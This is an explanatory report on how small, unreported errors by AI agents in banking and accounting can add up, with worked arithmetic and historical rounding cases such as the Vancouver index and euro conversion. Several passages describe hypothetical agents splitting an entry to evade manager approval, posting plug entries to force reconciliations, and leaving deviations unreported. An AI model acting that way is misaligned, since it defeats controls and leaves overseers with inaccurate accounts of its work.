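# Accumulation of small unflagged errors from autonomous AI agents in financial systems

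## What is a small unflagged error, and where could an AI agent make one?

Banks and other financial firms have begun to hand routine work to AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through software tools, such as posting a ledger entry or sending an order, over many steps and with little human direction. Like the people and programs that did this work before them, agents make mistakes. A large mistake tends to be noticed quickly because somebody is missing money, but a very small one can escape notice. If it repeats in the same direction thousands of times a day, it can add up to a loss, a wrong figure in the accounts or an understated risk.

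In a hypothetical case, a bank has an agent calculate each day's interest on 5,000 deposit accounts and post it to the ledger. On a balance of $1,260 at 4 percent a year, a day's interest is 13.8 cents, but the agent posts 13 because it drops fractions of a cent on every account. The lost fractions average about half a cent, so customers together receive about $25 a day less than the bank owes them, or roughly $9,000 over a year. Every entry balances, and the agent accurately reports at the end of each run that it posted 5,000 entries without exceptions.

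The 13-cent entry is an unflagged error, which is one that neither the agent nor any automatic check reports to a person who could act on it. If the agent writes "amounts truncated" to a log file that nobody opens, the error is still unflagged.

An undisclosed deviation is a departure from instructions or policy that the agent does not report, whatever the reason for it. An agent that rounds an amount incorrectly has made an error, and the error is also a deviation if the bank's policy requires rounding to the nearest cent. A deviation can also leave every figure correct. For example, if a manager must approve any entry above $10,000, an agent could bypass that control by splitting a $15,000 entry in two so that it need not wait for approval.

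### Direction, disclosure and cause

Discussions of such errors often conflate three questions: whether the error is random or systematic, whether anyone reports it, and whether it results from a goal the agent was pursuing or from a plain mistake. Random errors average zero, so they partly cancel when repeated, while a systematic error, or bias, has a nonzero average and adds up.

The direction of an error is poor evidence of its cause. Truncated interest always favours the bank, and a customer who found out might suspect theft, but a single call to the wrong rounding function produces the same pattern. A shortcut taken in pursuit of a goal, meanwhile, can produce errors with no consistent direction. An agent with a 6 p.m. deadline for valuing a portfolio might use yesterday's price for every bond whose data feed is slow, and the resulting values may be too high one day and too low the next.

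Whether an agent discloses an error is also separate from whether the error is biased or random. An agent can report a bias ("I cut all amounts to whole cents"), which lets somebody fix it quickly. It can also fail to report a random error that never adds up to much.

Cause is the hardest of the three to establish, since the ledger holds 13 cents either way, but it affects the remedy. A wrong rounding function needs only one repair, while an agent that takes shortcuts to reach its target may find another when the first is blocked. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, an opinion piece for bankers, makes the related point that an agent pursuing its assigned goal can take an unexpected action, which may be hard to spot in real time, and that the trouble can compound as the agent keeps working inside the bank's systems.

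### What bookkeeping catches by itself

Double-entry bookkeeping, the method behind nearly all company accounts, records each transaction at least twice, as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another. When a bank pays interest, it debits interest expense and credits the customer's deposit. Total debits must equal total credits, so a figure mistyped on one side shows up at once, but the totals still match if the same wrong figure appears on both sides.

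Reconciliation is the comparison of two records of the same thing, such as a ledger and a bank statement, with an explanation for every difference. Much of the labour in trade accounting is reconciling internal ledgers with counterparties' confirmations and external bank statements, according to Indranil Bandyopadhyay of the research firm Forrester, quoted in American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*. Reconciliation works only to the extent that the two records are independent. In the invented case, the customer's statement and the interest entry come from the same ledger, so a reconciliation would compare 13 cents with 13 cents and find no difference.

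Whether that entry is biased depends on whether the amount is truncated or rounded. Truncating a positive amount to the cent cuts off the remaining digits, which loses between nothing and just under one cent. Rounding to the nearest cent errs by up to half a cent in either direction. If the fractions of a cent are evenly spread, truncation loses half a cent on average, while the average rounding error is close to zero.

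Arithmetic is only one way to go wrong. The examples below are invented too.

| Kind of error | Example | Do debits still equal credits? | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | The agent posts 13.8 cents of interest as 13 | Yes | Recalculating interest from the balance and the rate |
| Wrong classification | The agent books a $900 repair as new equipment, which raises this year's profit | Yes | Reading the invoice |
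| Omitted item | The agent skips a bill that arrived on the last day of the month | Yes | The supplier's own statement |
| Duplicated item | The connection drops, the agent tries again, and the ledger holds one payment twice | Yes | The bank statement |
| Changed parameter | The agent rewrites risk code and turns 252 trading days a year into 260 | The ledger is not involved | Running old and new code on the same data |
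| Plug entry | The agent posts $4.17 to "miscellaneous expense" so that the ledger matches the bank statement | Yes | Asking for the document behind the entry |

A plug entry has no real transaction behind it and is made so that two records agree. It is worse than its size suggests because it removes the difference that reconciliation could otherwise find, such as one left by an omitted bill or a double payment. Of the errors in the table, it also follows most naturally from a goal, because a plug appears to satisfy an instruction like "clear all unmatched items by Friday."

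### Where an agent could make one

Reuters' *Wall Street banks ramp up digital assistants* (2026) reports that agents at the Swiss bank UBS can already trade and complete money transfers once a financial adviser has settled on a transaction with the client. Any error an agent makes in carrying out the transaction therefore occurs after the human decision.

In pricing, a language model may help build the software that quotes prices rather than quote them itself. A Risk.net teaser that runs alongside *For AI's magic hammer, every problem becomes a nail* describes banks using Anthropic's Claude and similar models to build bots that answer clients' requests for currency quotes. Suppose such a bot truncates a price of 1.08457 dollars per euro to 1.0845. On an order for 10 million euros, the difference is $700, or about two-thirds of a basis point (one hundredth of one percent). The bank loses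 that money when the client buys euros and gains it when the client sells. The errors could therefore nearly cancel out at one bank but cause steady losses at another whose clients mostly buy.

Ledger entries are the more obvious place, especially during the month-end close, when accountants post the remaining items, reconcile the accounts and lock the period. Goldman Sachs plans to use Claude agents for trade accounting. Its chief information officer, Marco Argenti, told American Banker that rules already handle most transactions, but a bank may process hundreds of millions a day, and if even 1 percent fit no rule, that leaves thousands of exceptions, although 1 percent of a hundred million is actually a million. Agents would handle those exceptions by making what he called "micro decisions within boundaries".

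This makes checking harder. Bandyopadhyay is right that a program can verify many outputs in trade accounting, for instance by comparing a settlement amount that the agent has extracted with the ledger entry. That works when there is an independent record of the same number. It works less well for a judgement about which account an unusual item belongs in, and the agent is there to handle unusual items. Jonathan Pelosi, who heads financial services at Anthropic, told the same publication that no AI system can guarantee zero errors and that Claude's training leads it to report uncertainty when data are ambiguous. When an agent truncates interest, however, the data are not ambiguous, so it has no such uncertainty to report.

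In risk code, by contrast, an agent has to make an error only once for it to recur. The changed parameter in the table is an example. Many banks measure market risk by value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in a hundred. A common calculation converts a yearly measure of price swings into a daily one by dividing it by the square root of the number of trading days in a year. If an agent replaces 252 days with 260, the daily figure comes out about 1.5 percent too low. Ordinary code then repeats the error every day for every trading desk that runs it, with no agent involved.

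At Goldman, as Argenti describes it, a human developer sets the specification, a coding agent writes and tests the code, and humans review the result. The agent's own tests are the weak point for catching small errors, because an agent that put 260 in the code is likely to put 260 in the test. Banks disagree about who should have such tools. According to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026), Goldman first encouraged bankers and traders to build their own applications, then restricted AI coding tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, citing productivity and risk management. Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds them responsible for the code they commit.

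That responsibility is part of a wider scheme that banks call the three lines of defence. The first line is the business unit, which does the work and runs the everyday checks on it. The second is a separate risk function, which sets limits and challenges the unit's methods and models. The third is internal audit, which tests whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board. An agent that posts entries is in the first line, as is the manager who supervises it. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), which followed discussions in late 2025, lists cautious risk functions and traditional model validation among the things that slow AI deployment, though caution and validation are arguably part of the second line's job.

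### How far financial firms use agents in late 2026

About half of financial firms say they are trying out AI agents. A June 2026 survey by KPMG, one of the large accounting firms, found that 51 percent of banks were piloting them, Reuters reported. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) says that 52 percent of financial firms were experimenting with agentic AI and more than 80 percent had adopted AI of some kind. "Piloting" and "experimenting" can both describe a single team with a trial licence, so the two similar figures may not reflect similar levels of use.

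BNY, a US bank that holds and moves assets for other institutions, offers more detail than most. In February it had 134 "digital employees" and about 48,100 human staff, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026). Each digital employee has a human manager and logins to the bank's systems. One of them corrects faulty payment details and submits the corrected payment to a person for review. Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm*, a vendor's case study, reports that this kind of validation now takes under 30 seconds, down from five or six minutes, and that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80 percent. These figures measure speed rather than accuracy, because an investigation can also close when nobody notices that the correction was slightly wrong.

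In February, OODA Loop's *Goldman Sachs is tapping Anthropic's AI model to automate accounting, compliance roles* described Goldman's accounting agents as "in the early stages", and in July Reuters still described them as in development. Morgan Stanley told Reuters that its agents would have no autonomy to make decisions on portfolios. Most recently, in early December, the Canadian bank BMO was promoting agentic card servicing to investors, according to PYMNTS's *BMO Touts Agentic Card Servicing as Income Climbs 10%* (2026).

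Evidence on investment funds and accounting firms is thinner. According to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026), Citadel uses Claude for financial modelling and Barclays runs about 120,000 client emails a day through it. The article also relays Anthropic's statement that the ten largest Fortune 500 banks are its customers. Being a customer or using Claude to sort email does not mean that a bank gives an agent access to its ledger. Reuters reports that KPMG advises banks on which roles to give to agents, but that is not evidence that KPMG uses agents in its own audits. SAP, whose software runs many companies' accounts, promotes more than 200 specialised agents for business processes. In *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, SAP researchers Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026) tested the coordination of up to 200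 simulated agents and wrote that the results do not establish readiness for live use.

There are good reasons to discount all of these claims somewhat. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise caution because the industry has neither a clear definition of adoption nor a way to measure the return on it. A source in Global Finance's *AI In Finance* describes a "fine line" between true agentic AI and robotic process automation, which only replays scripted steps. Adoption estimates vary widely even for AI in general. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites one official survey in which 21 percent of finance and real estate firms had adopted AI by early 2025, and another, published in 2024, in which about 75 percent of the financial firms surveyed had. Firm size probably explains part of the gap, since large firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of small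 ones.

In mid-2025, Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2025) judged in *Why agentic is so hard* that banks were "overpromising and underdelivering" on agents. Finadium's *Evident*, a summary of the same briefing, noted that even BNY and Capital One kept humans in the loop at every step. A year later, Bhavi Mehta of the consultancy Bain told Reuters that banks mostly use agents internally and keep a person involved in any critical function. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have been asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

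Human review catches some errors more easily than others. A reviewer at BNY has a fair chance of stopping a payment to Western Australia that has the wrong country code, but someone reviewing 13 cents of interest on a balance of $1,260 would have to redo the calculation to tell whether it was right.

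## When do small errors cancel, and when do they add up?

A reviewer who lets the 13-cent posting through costs one customer less than a cent. The cost of a year of such postings depends on the average error. If the errors average zero, their total grows only with the square root of the number of postings. If they lean even slightly in one direction, the total eventually grows in proportion to the number of postings, which is far faster.

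### The two growth laws

Suppose an agent makes n postings and each is wrong by a small amount. Let d be the average error, or bias, and let s be the standard deviation, which measures how far individual errors typically lie from that average. The expected total error is n × d, so doubling the number of postings doubles it.

For the random part, take two errors, a and b, that each average zero and have standard deviation s. Suppose they are also independent, so that neither gives any information about the other. The square of their sum is a² + b² + 2ab. On average, a² and b² each equal s², and 2ab is zero because b offsets a as much as it reinforces it. The average square of the total, called its variance, is therefore 2s². For n errors, the same steps give a variance of n s² and a standard deviation of s√n, so a hundred times as many postings produce only ten times as much random error.

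The accumulated bias exceeds the typical accumulated random error after n = (s/d)² postings, where d is the average error per posting and s is the standard deviation of those errors. If d is one hundredth of s, this takes 10,000 postings. A clerk who makes 40 postings a day reaches that number in a year of work, while a system that makes a million a day around the clock reaches it in about a quarter of an hour.

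Bhola and Duraisamy (2024) found in *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* that bounds on the total rounding error in computer arithmetic grow roughly as √n when the errors average close to zero, and can grow faster when they do not. They warn that the zero average, which most earlier work assumed, may not hold in practice. Strict independence between errors matters less, since Ipsen and Zhou (2019) derived one of their bounds without it in *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products*. They acknowledge, however, that some critics doubt that rounding errors behave like random variables at all.

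### A year of postings

Suppose a bank posts a million interest amounts a day for 250 days, or 250 million in all, and every fraction of a cent is equally likely. An agent that truncates each amount to a whole cent drops half a cent on average, so customers receive $1.25 million less than the bank owes them. The average loss is slightly smaller when only one digit is dropped. Floyd (1985), in *Many a nickle makes a muckle*, put it at 0.45 of a unit in the third decimal place for the Vancouver stock index, which lost its fourth decimal place at every update.

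If the agent rounds to the nearest cent instead, the errors spread evenly over a range one cent wide, with a standard deviation of 1/√12 of a cent, or about 0.29 cents. Multiplying that by the square root of the year's 250 million postings, about 15,800, gives a typical error of about $46 in the total.

With truncation, the bias is larger than s, so it exceeds the random error from the first posting. A language model may be more likely to truncate occasionally than every time. If the agent rounds correctly 99 times in 100 and truncates once, the bias is only 0.005 cents per posting, but the accumulated bias exceeds the random error after about 3,400 postings.

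| Postings | Expected loss if the agent always truncates | Expected loss if it truncates 1 in 100 | Standard deviation if it always rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $50 | $0.50 | $0.29 |
| 1 million (one day) | $5,000 | $50 | $2.89 |
| 250 million (one year) | $1.25 million | $12,500 | $46 |

The $46 figure holds only if the amounts vary. When the same amount recurs, rounding to the nearest value makes the same error every time. *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by adding up copies of π, each rounded to 3.142. Every copy is too large by about 0.00041, so the errors add up. At the bank, a day's interest on $1,260 is 13.81 cents, which rounds to 14. If all the balances were $1,260, the bank would overpay by about $480,000 a year under a rule that most people would call fair. No bank has a million identical balances, but standard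 fees and fixed instalments do repeat.

Stochastic rounding, the subject of that survey, removes this bias by rounding up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. It would round 13.81 cents to 14 about 81 percent of the time. The total error then grows as √n even when the amounts are identical, but two runs on the same data can produce different amounts, which is a drawback for a ledger. A simpler remedy is to carry the fraction forward. The agent posts 13 cents today, adds the remaining 0.81 to tomorrow's interest and posts 14 then, so the account never falls a full cent behind.

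### When one result feeds the next

Carrying a result forward can also make errors add up. *Reduced-Precision Stochastic Simulation for Mathematical Biology* (2026) explains that rounding to the nearest value becomes biased when a program adds small amounts to a large running total. In the common 32-bit number format, a total of $20 million can change only in steps of $2. Adding 14 cents therefore leaves it unchanged, and a million such additions would lose $140,000. Software that counts money in whole cents avoids this, but a reporting script that an agent writes quickly might not. Specialists can miss the problem too. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) traces the collapse of a language model's training to 16-bit rounding errors that mostly went in the same direction and built up over many additions.

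An agent can also carry its own mistakes forward in its context, the record of earlier steps that the language model reads before taking the next one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models by giving them a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers, naming one word per turn and asking for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of the runs.

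The researchers then planted wrong totals in the record. The more errors the record contained, the less accurately the models made the next addition, even though a correct addition to a wrong total counted as correct. The error rate therefore rose during the task, whereas the growth laws above assume that d and s stay constant. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. The best of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and stronger models have appeared since. The researchers did not measure whether the mistakes tended to be too high or too low, so their results don't show how far a sum of money would drift.

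In writing about AI agents, "compounding error" usually refers to the chance of finishing a task without any mistake. An agent that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time, independently, completes 1,000 steps without error only 37 percent of the time. This figure doesn't measure how large the mistakes are or whether they cancel. It is also only a rough measure of reliability, because it assumes that errors are independent, while *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes evidence that failures cluster at particular stages of a task.

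In finance, compounding usually means that a percentage error applies to a balance that already contains earlier ones. Suppose an agent understates a fund's return by one basis point every trading day and starts each day from its own previous figure. After 250 days, the reported value is about 97.5 percent of the correct one (0.9999^250), a shortfall of about $2.5 million on a $100 million fund.

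Almost all of the 2.5 percent shortfall in the first year comes from repetition, since 250 daily errors of one basis point add up to 2.5 percent even without compounding. Compounding becomes noticeable over longer periods. After ten years the shortfall would be 22 percent, compared with 25 percent without compounding, while an overstatement of one basis point a day would have grown to 28 percent. A random daily error with a standard deviation of one basis point would typically leave the fund's value off by only 0.16 percent after the first year.

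### When many agents err together

Errors that do not cancel over time may still cancel across agents if the agents err independently. But agents that run on the same model with the same instructions may well misread the same invoice in the same way.

When agents' errors are correlated, the products of different agents' errors in the earlier derivation average r s² instead of zero. Here r is the correlation, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that move exactly together. Among n agents there are n(n − 1) such products, so the variance of the total becomes n s²(1 + (n − 1)r).

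Suppose 100 agents each close the books of one subsidiary, and each agent's monthly error averages zero with a standard deviation of $100.

| Correlation between agents | Standard deviation of the total error | Number of independent agents whose average would be as reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 100 |
| 0.3 | about $5,540 | about 3.3 |
| 1 | $10,000 | 1 |

Even a fairly modest correlation between agents' errors removes most of the benefit of averaging many agents. At a correlation of 0.3, the average of 100 agents is hardly more reliable than that of three independent ones. Adding another 900 would barely help, because the equivalent number of independent agents can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) concluded more generally that estimates from dependent sources are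 equivalent to a smaller number of independent estimates.

Correlated errors can still average zero over time. If all 100 agents misread an ambiguous exchange-rate table in March, they may err in the opposite direction in April. But if the common cause is a fixed feature of the model or its instructions, it persists from month to month. The correlated errors seen in one month are then part of a bias over the year, and the total error grows in proportion to the number of months rather than its square root.

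### Limits and covenants

The harm so far has been proportional to the error, but near a threshold, a small difference in a figure can determine whether something large happens. A loan covenant, for example, is a borrower's promise to its lender, such as keeping debt below four times annual earnings. A company with $400 million of debt and $99.8 million of earnings has a ratio of 4.01 and has broken that promise. If errors in its ledger overstate earnings by $300,000, or 0.3 percent, the ratio comes out just under 4 and the lender does not learn that it could act.

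The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), guidance from the staff of the US securities regulator, lists reasons why a small misstatement may be material, including that it affects compliance with loan covenants or turns a loss into a profit. A small error can matter in much the same way when it moves a figure across a risk limit. Suppose a trading desk has a value-at-risk limit of $10 million and its true figure is $10.1 million. The risk code that assumes 260 trading days instead of 252 reports about $9.94 million, so the desk keeps trading.

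Random errors matter too, because they can cancel too late. If an error leads a lender to call in a loan or triggers a trade that should not have happened, an opposite error the next month does not reverse that action.

Rules can also set a threshold at which an accumulating error is treated as significant. Investors buy and sell units of most funds at the net asset value (NAV), which is the fund's assets minus its liabilities, divided by the number of units. Under rules from Luxembourg's financial regulator (CSSF, 2024) that took effect in January 2025, a NAV error is significant at 0.20 percent for money market funds, 0.50 percent for retail bond funds and generally 1 percent for retail equity funds. A shortfall of one basis point a day would reach those levels on the 21st, 51st and 101st trading days.

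When an error is below the threshold, the fund only has to correct its source and prevent a recurrence. Under the CSSF rules, however, successive errors that nobody has dealt with count as significant if they reach the threshold together, even when each was below it. This rule helps only once somebody has found the errors.

### What stops the growth

Errors often don't reach totals like the $1.25 million because firms regularly compare their records with somebody else's. Suppose an agent truncates the amounts of incoming payments in the ledger, while the bank statement shows them in full. If staff reconcile the two each month and correct the balance, the ledger is never off by more than about $104,000. If they do it daily, the limit is $5,000. Reconciliation also limits the buildup of random errors, but those grow more slowly to begin with.

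Comparing against an outside record works only if that record is independent, and the customer's interest statement is not. The comparison must also be sensitive enough to catch small errors. A program that checks payments one by one and ignores differences below a cent would pass all one million payments, but comparing the day's totals would show the missing $5,000.

Someone must then fix the cause. If staff only write off the difference each month, the error moves from the cash account to an expense account. Every reconciliation starts from a correct balance, but the write-offs still add up to $1.25 million by the end of the year.

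An agent's context can be reset in a similar way. Sinha and colleagues found that removing old turns limited the influence of earlier mistakes, although this works only for tasks that do not depend on those turns. An agent that has to match a refund to a payment from three weeks ago still needs the old record.

Errors that cannot accumulate may still distort short-term changes. In *Rounding errors and index numbers*, Gittings studied an old US consumer price index that statisticians had rescaled to a later base year and rounded to one decimal place. Each month's figure was rounded separately, so average inflation was preserved, but the monthly changes were distorted. The number of months with no change in prices from 1959 to 1970 rose from 20 to 62 out of 144. In simulations where inflation carried over from one month to the next with a true coefficient of 0.5, the same rescaling and rounding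 reduced the average estimate of that coefficient from 0.48 to 0.22. A trading or risk model that uses monthly changes would be affected by this distortion, even though the long-run average looked right.

Biases can also offset each other. If an agent truncates both the interest a bank pays depositors and the interest it charges borrowers, the bank gains on deposits and loses on loans. With equal numbers of postings, the expected effect on its profit is zero. This is less dependable than a reset because it lasts only while the volumes match and nobody fixes only one of the calculations. If an engineer corrects only the loan calculation, the full deposit bias then affects the bank's profit.

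### Who bears an error that nets to zero

With 250 million postings on each side, the depositors in that example are $1.25 million short and the borrowers are $1.25 million ahead. The bank's net interest income is almost exactly right, so a check on that figure would not catch the errors. Errors cancel for a particular person only if that person receives both the gains and the losses.

In accounts, errors that cancel in the total can still mislead people who read the individual lines. The SEC staff gives the example of a company that materially overstates its revenue and overstates its expenses by the same amount. Its profit is correct, but its statements are still misleading. Offsetting errors can also do harm in insurance pricing. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* describes an audit of one insurer, which found that underwriters' prices for identical policies differed by a median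 of 55 percent. The overpriced policies drove customers away and the underpriced ones lost money, so the errors would have hurt the insurer even if the average price had been correct.

Overpayments and underpayments to the same person may not cancel if they fall in different pay periods. The Australian retailers Woolworths and Coles paid some staff an annual salary that was supposed to cover overtime, so that paying more than was owed in one fortnight could make up for paying less in another. Squire Patton Boggs' *Federal Court Decision in FWO v Woolworths & Coles* reports that in September 2025 the Federal Court of Australia held that employers must pay entitlements in full in each pay period, without pooling across periods. A payroll agent whose errors average zero over a year could therefore still put an employer in breach in every period when the agent underpays.

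The CSSF rules allow a fund to net an investor's gains against that investor's losses only if it can show that the same final beneficiary made all the transactions. Suppose a significant error makes a fund's NAV too low for a week, and investors who sell lose $50,000 while those who buy gain $50,000. The fund must compensate the sellers, but in principle it should not ask ordinary retail buyers to return their gains. The gains and losses cancel across investors, but whoever caused the error still has to pay $50,000.

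## What happened in past rounding and truncation incidents?

In January 1982, the Vancouver Stock Exchange launched an index of its roughly 1,500 stocks with a starting value of 1,000. By November 1983 the index stood at 524.811, and the exchange corrected it to 1,098.892. The index had lost about 574 points through repeated truncation, with each truncation removing less than a thousandth of a point.

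### The Vancouver index

The Vancouver Stock Exchange's computer calculated the index to four decimal places and dropped the last one without rounding. *The Vancouver Stock Exchange's Rounding Error* (chrissyjones, 2020) gives the example of 532.7528, which became 532.752 instead of 532.753. Each update started from the previous shortened value, so the losses carried over, and there were often as many as 3,000 updates a day.

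In 1985 Floyd, a computer scientist, tested a Toronto Star report that the Vancouver Stock Exchange index had been losing about a point a day. He estimated that each truncation removed 0.00045 points on average, since the dropped fourth decimal digit averages 4.5. At that rate, losing a point a day takes roughly 2,200 daily updates, which is plausible. The estimate also fits the total loss of 574.081 points, which would take about 1.28 million truncations, or 2,800 a day over some 460 trading days.

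The fit is looser when the period is split in two. According to the newspaper, the index stood at 725 after a year when it should have been 960, a loss of about 20 points a month. It lost the other 339 points in the next ten months, which would take about 3,600 updates a day. Trading was heavy in 1983, which set records for shares and trades that stood until 1986, according to The Northern Miner's *VSE breaks records in volume, value*. The first year's shortfall may also have grown. If each update applied a percentage change to the previous value, those 235 points would have become about 269 as the true index rose from 960 to 1,099.

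Rounding, the usual fix suggested for the exchange's error, would still have left a small upward bias if the computer really calculated only four decimals. chrissyjones shows this fix as a change to one command. Ordinary rounding always rounds a final 5 up, even though it is exactly halfway, so the average error is +0.00005 rather than zero. After 1.28 million updates, the index would have been about 64 points too high. Rounding exact halves to the nearest even digit removes this bias, and keeping more decimals between updates makes it much smaller.

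Accounts of the case differ on details. The University of Texas' *Disasters due to rounding error* reports that the index fell to 520 and that the exchange updated it after every transaction. The Northern Miner's figures imply about 9,000 trades a day in 1983. Truncating the index that often would have lowered it by four points a day and reduced it to zero in about a year. Both accounts could be right if two-thirds of trades took place at an unchanged price, since recalculating an unchanged index leaves nothing to truncate.

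None of these accounts explains why the exchange took 22 months to correct an index that was falling while markets elsewhere rose. Part of the reason may be that the true index also fell in the first year, from 1,000 to 960, so the published index exaggerated the fall but moved in the right direction. The daily loss was also small, about 0.1 percent of the index at the start and 0.3 percent at the end, and could easily pass for ordinary price movement. The exchange's reputation may have helped make bad results believable. Its nickname was North America's "biggest crap-shoot", according to *Despite repeated promises that a clean up is on the way* (Goode, 1983), a captioned newspaper photograph from that April.

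The discrepancy should have been harder to miss in 1983, when the true index rose by 14 percent and the published one fell by 28 percent. The encyclopedia entry *Vancouver Stock Exchange* lists an 8 November Wall Street Journal article about the rounding problem. The Toronto Star reported in a headline three weeks later that the index had the "right number at last", so the exchange apparently knew the cause before it had a corrected figure.

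### Rounding a price index twice

Vancouver's error grew because each update started from a truncated value. The consumer price index, which Gittings, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, studied in 1991, had no such feedback, and its statisticians rounded to the nearest tenth of a point. Rescaling the index to a later base year caused the problem. After the inflation of the 1970s, statisticians had to multiply the figures for the 1960s by about 0.3 and then round them again.

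The last five months of 1960 show the effect.

| Month | Original index | Monthly change | Rescaled index | Monthly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 103.2 | | 29.8 | |
| September | 103.3 | 0.10% | 29.8 | 0.00% |
| October | 103.7 | 0.39% | 29.9 | 0.34% |
| November | 103.8 | 0.10% | 30.0 | 0.33% |
| December | 103.9 | 0.10% | 30.0 | 0.00% |

Both versions show prices rising by about 0.7 percent over the four months. But the rescaled index can only change in steps of a tenth of a point, which is now a third of a percent, so inflation appears to stop, jump for two months and stop again. Rescaling reduced the number of different sizes of monthly change in the 1959 to 1970 figures from twelve to five.

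To see how this would affect a statistical model, Gittings generated 400 artificial price series of 144 months each and rounded them in different ways. In the worst case, the estimate of how far inflation carries over from month to month fell by more than half. Most of the distortion came from the rescaling, since rounding alone lowered the average estimate only from 0.48 to 0.45. The distortion was smaller when inflation varied more, because the rounding error was then smaller relative to the actual movements.

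A second simulation is more worrying because rounding made the estimate less accurate but improved the model's fit, so an analyst comparing the rounded and unrounded results would probably have preferred the wrong one. In this simulation, half of each month's shock to the change in inflation reversed the following month, which corresponds to a coefficient of −0.5. With unrounded data, the average estimate was −0.50 and the model explained 20 percent of the variation. After rescaling by 0.3 and rounding, the estimate was −0.74 and the model explained 39 percent. Rounding itself creates reversals, because a month that rounds up tends to be followed by a smaller change, and the estimate included these reversals along with the real ones.

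Gittings recommended that agencies publish more digits. Until they did, users could smooth the data or work with longer periods, though he warned that neither would always be appropriate.

### Euro conversion

When European governments replaced their national currencies with the euro, banks and companies had to convert enormous numbers of balances, prices and contracts. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1103/97* (1997) set the rules for rounding more than a year before the currency existed, early enough to deal with the problem before it caused trouble.

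Article 4 required the European Union to state each conversion rate as the value of one euro in the national currency, with six significant figures, and prohibited rounding or truncating the rate when converting. One euro became 1.95583 German marks, for instance. In a later regulation, the European Union gave accuracy as the reason for the six figures and declined to define inverse rates or direct rates between two national currencies.

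The ban on shortcuts makes sense when there are millions of conversions. To turn marks into euros, a bank had to divide by 1.95583. If it had instead multiplied by the inverse, rounded to 0.511292, the result on a million marks would have been 12 cents too high, and the error would have had the same sign on every conversion.

The Bank of Finland's *Euro exchange rates* explains that an amount converted from one national currency to another had to go through the euro first, and that the intermediate euro amount had to keep at least three decimals. A cent was worth about 19 Italian lire, so rounding the intermediate amount to the nearest cent could shift the result by almost 10 lire. Keeping three decimals reduced the possible shift to just under one lira at most.

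These rules were clearer about the conversion rate than about which amounts to round. In 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled in a case between a Hamburg consumer association and the phone company O2 over the rounding of converted amounts in a telecommunications contract. Which amounts are rounded can matter a good deal when unit prices are small. For example, a hypothetical tariff of 0.15 marks a minute converts to 7.67 euro cents. Rounding the tariff to 8 cents raises every bill by 4.3 percent, while rounding only the final bill changes it by half a cent at most.

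### Stolen fractions of a cent

Nobody pocketed the points missing from Vancouver's index. *The Deadly Consequences of Rounding Errors* (Varshney, 2019) recalls the films *Office Space* and *Superman III*, in which characters, by contrast, grow rich by collecting the fractions of a cent left over from rounding. Similar stories circulate about unnamed programmers at unnamed banks, but they cannot be verified without a court record, a defendant or at least an identifiable bank.

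Stealing the truncated fractions works arithmetically, but the thief must credit them to an account he controls, which a faulty rounding function does not do. Anyone who examines that account will see a stream of money that no customer paid in, which is far better evidence of intent than the truncated postings alone.

### The missing fours in company earnings

A manager can also gain from a fraction of a cent without taking it, by having it rounded up in the company's reported earnings. Companies usually report earnings per share (EPS), which is profit divided by the number of shares, in whole cents. An EPS of 13.4 cents is rounded down to 13, while 13.5 is rounded up to 14. A company with 31 million shares needs only $31,000 more profit to move from 13.4 to 13.5 cents. If stock analysts have forecast 14 cents, the company would miss the forecast without that $31,000 and meet it with it.

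Grundfest and Malenko (2009), in *Quadrophobia*, looked for signs that managers were closing such gaps. If nobody adjusts the results, each digit should appear in the tenths-of-a-cent place about 10 percent of the time. In nearly 489,000 quarterly results from 1980 to 2006, the digit 4 appeared only 8.5 percent of the time, according to Crossing Wall Street's *Wall Street Loves to Round Up*. That is about 7,300 fewer fours than expected, while chance would typically move the count by about 210. The digits 2 and 3 were also too rare. Turning a 4 into a 5 required only a small adjustment, with a median of $31,000 and a mean of $149,000, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Quadrophobia* (2010).

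Loss-making quarters are a good test of this explanation. A loss of 13.5 cents rounds to 14, so a manager would rather have a 4 than a 5 in the tenths place. The study's *Online Appendix for “Quadrophobia”* shows that the pattern reverses, with the digits 1 to 4 too common and 5 to 9 too rare. Low digits might be somewhat more common in losses for other reasons, but the largest drop between neighbouring digits is from 4, at 10.3 percent, to 5, at 9.6 percent, where the rounding changes direction.

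The appendix also examines how managers might do it. By the time a company knows its unrounded EPS, the quarter is over and it is too late to cut research spending or offer discounts. The researchers found no link between such measures and the missing fours, but they did find one with working capital accruals, which are entries for short-term income and costs that have not yet turned into cash, such as bonuses the company expects to pay. These accruals involve estimates, which managers can change quickly even after the quarter ends.

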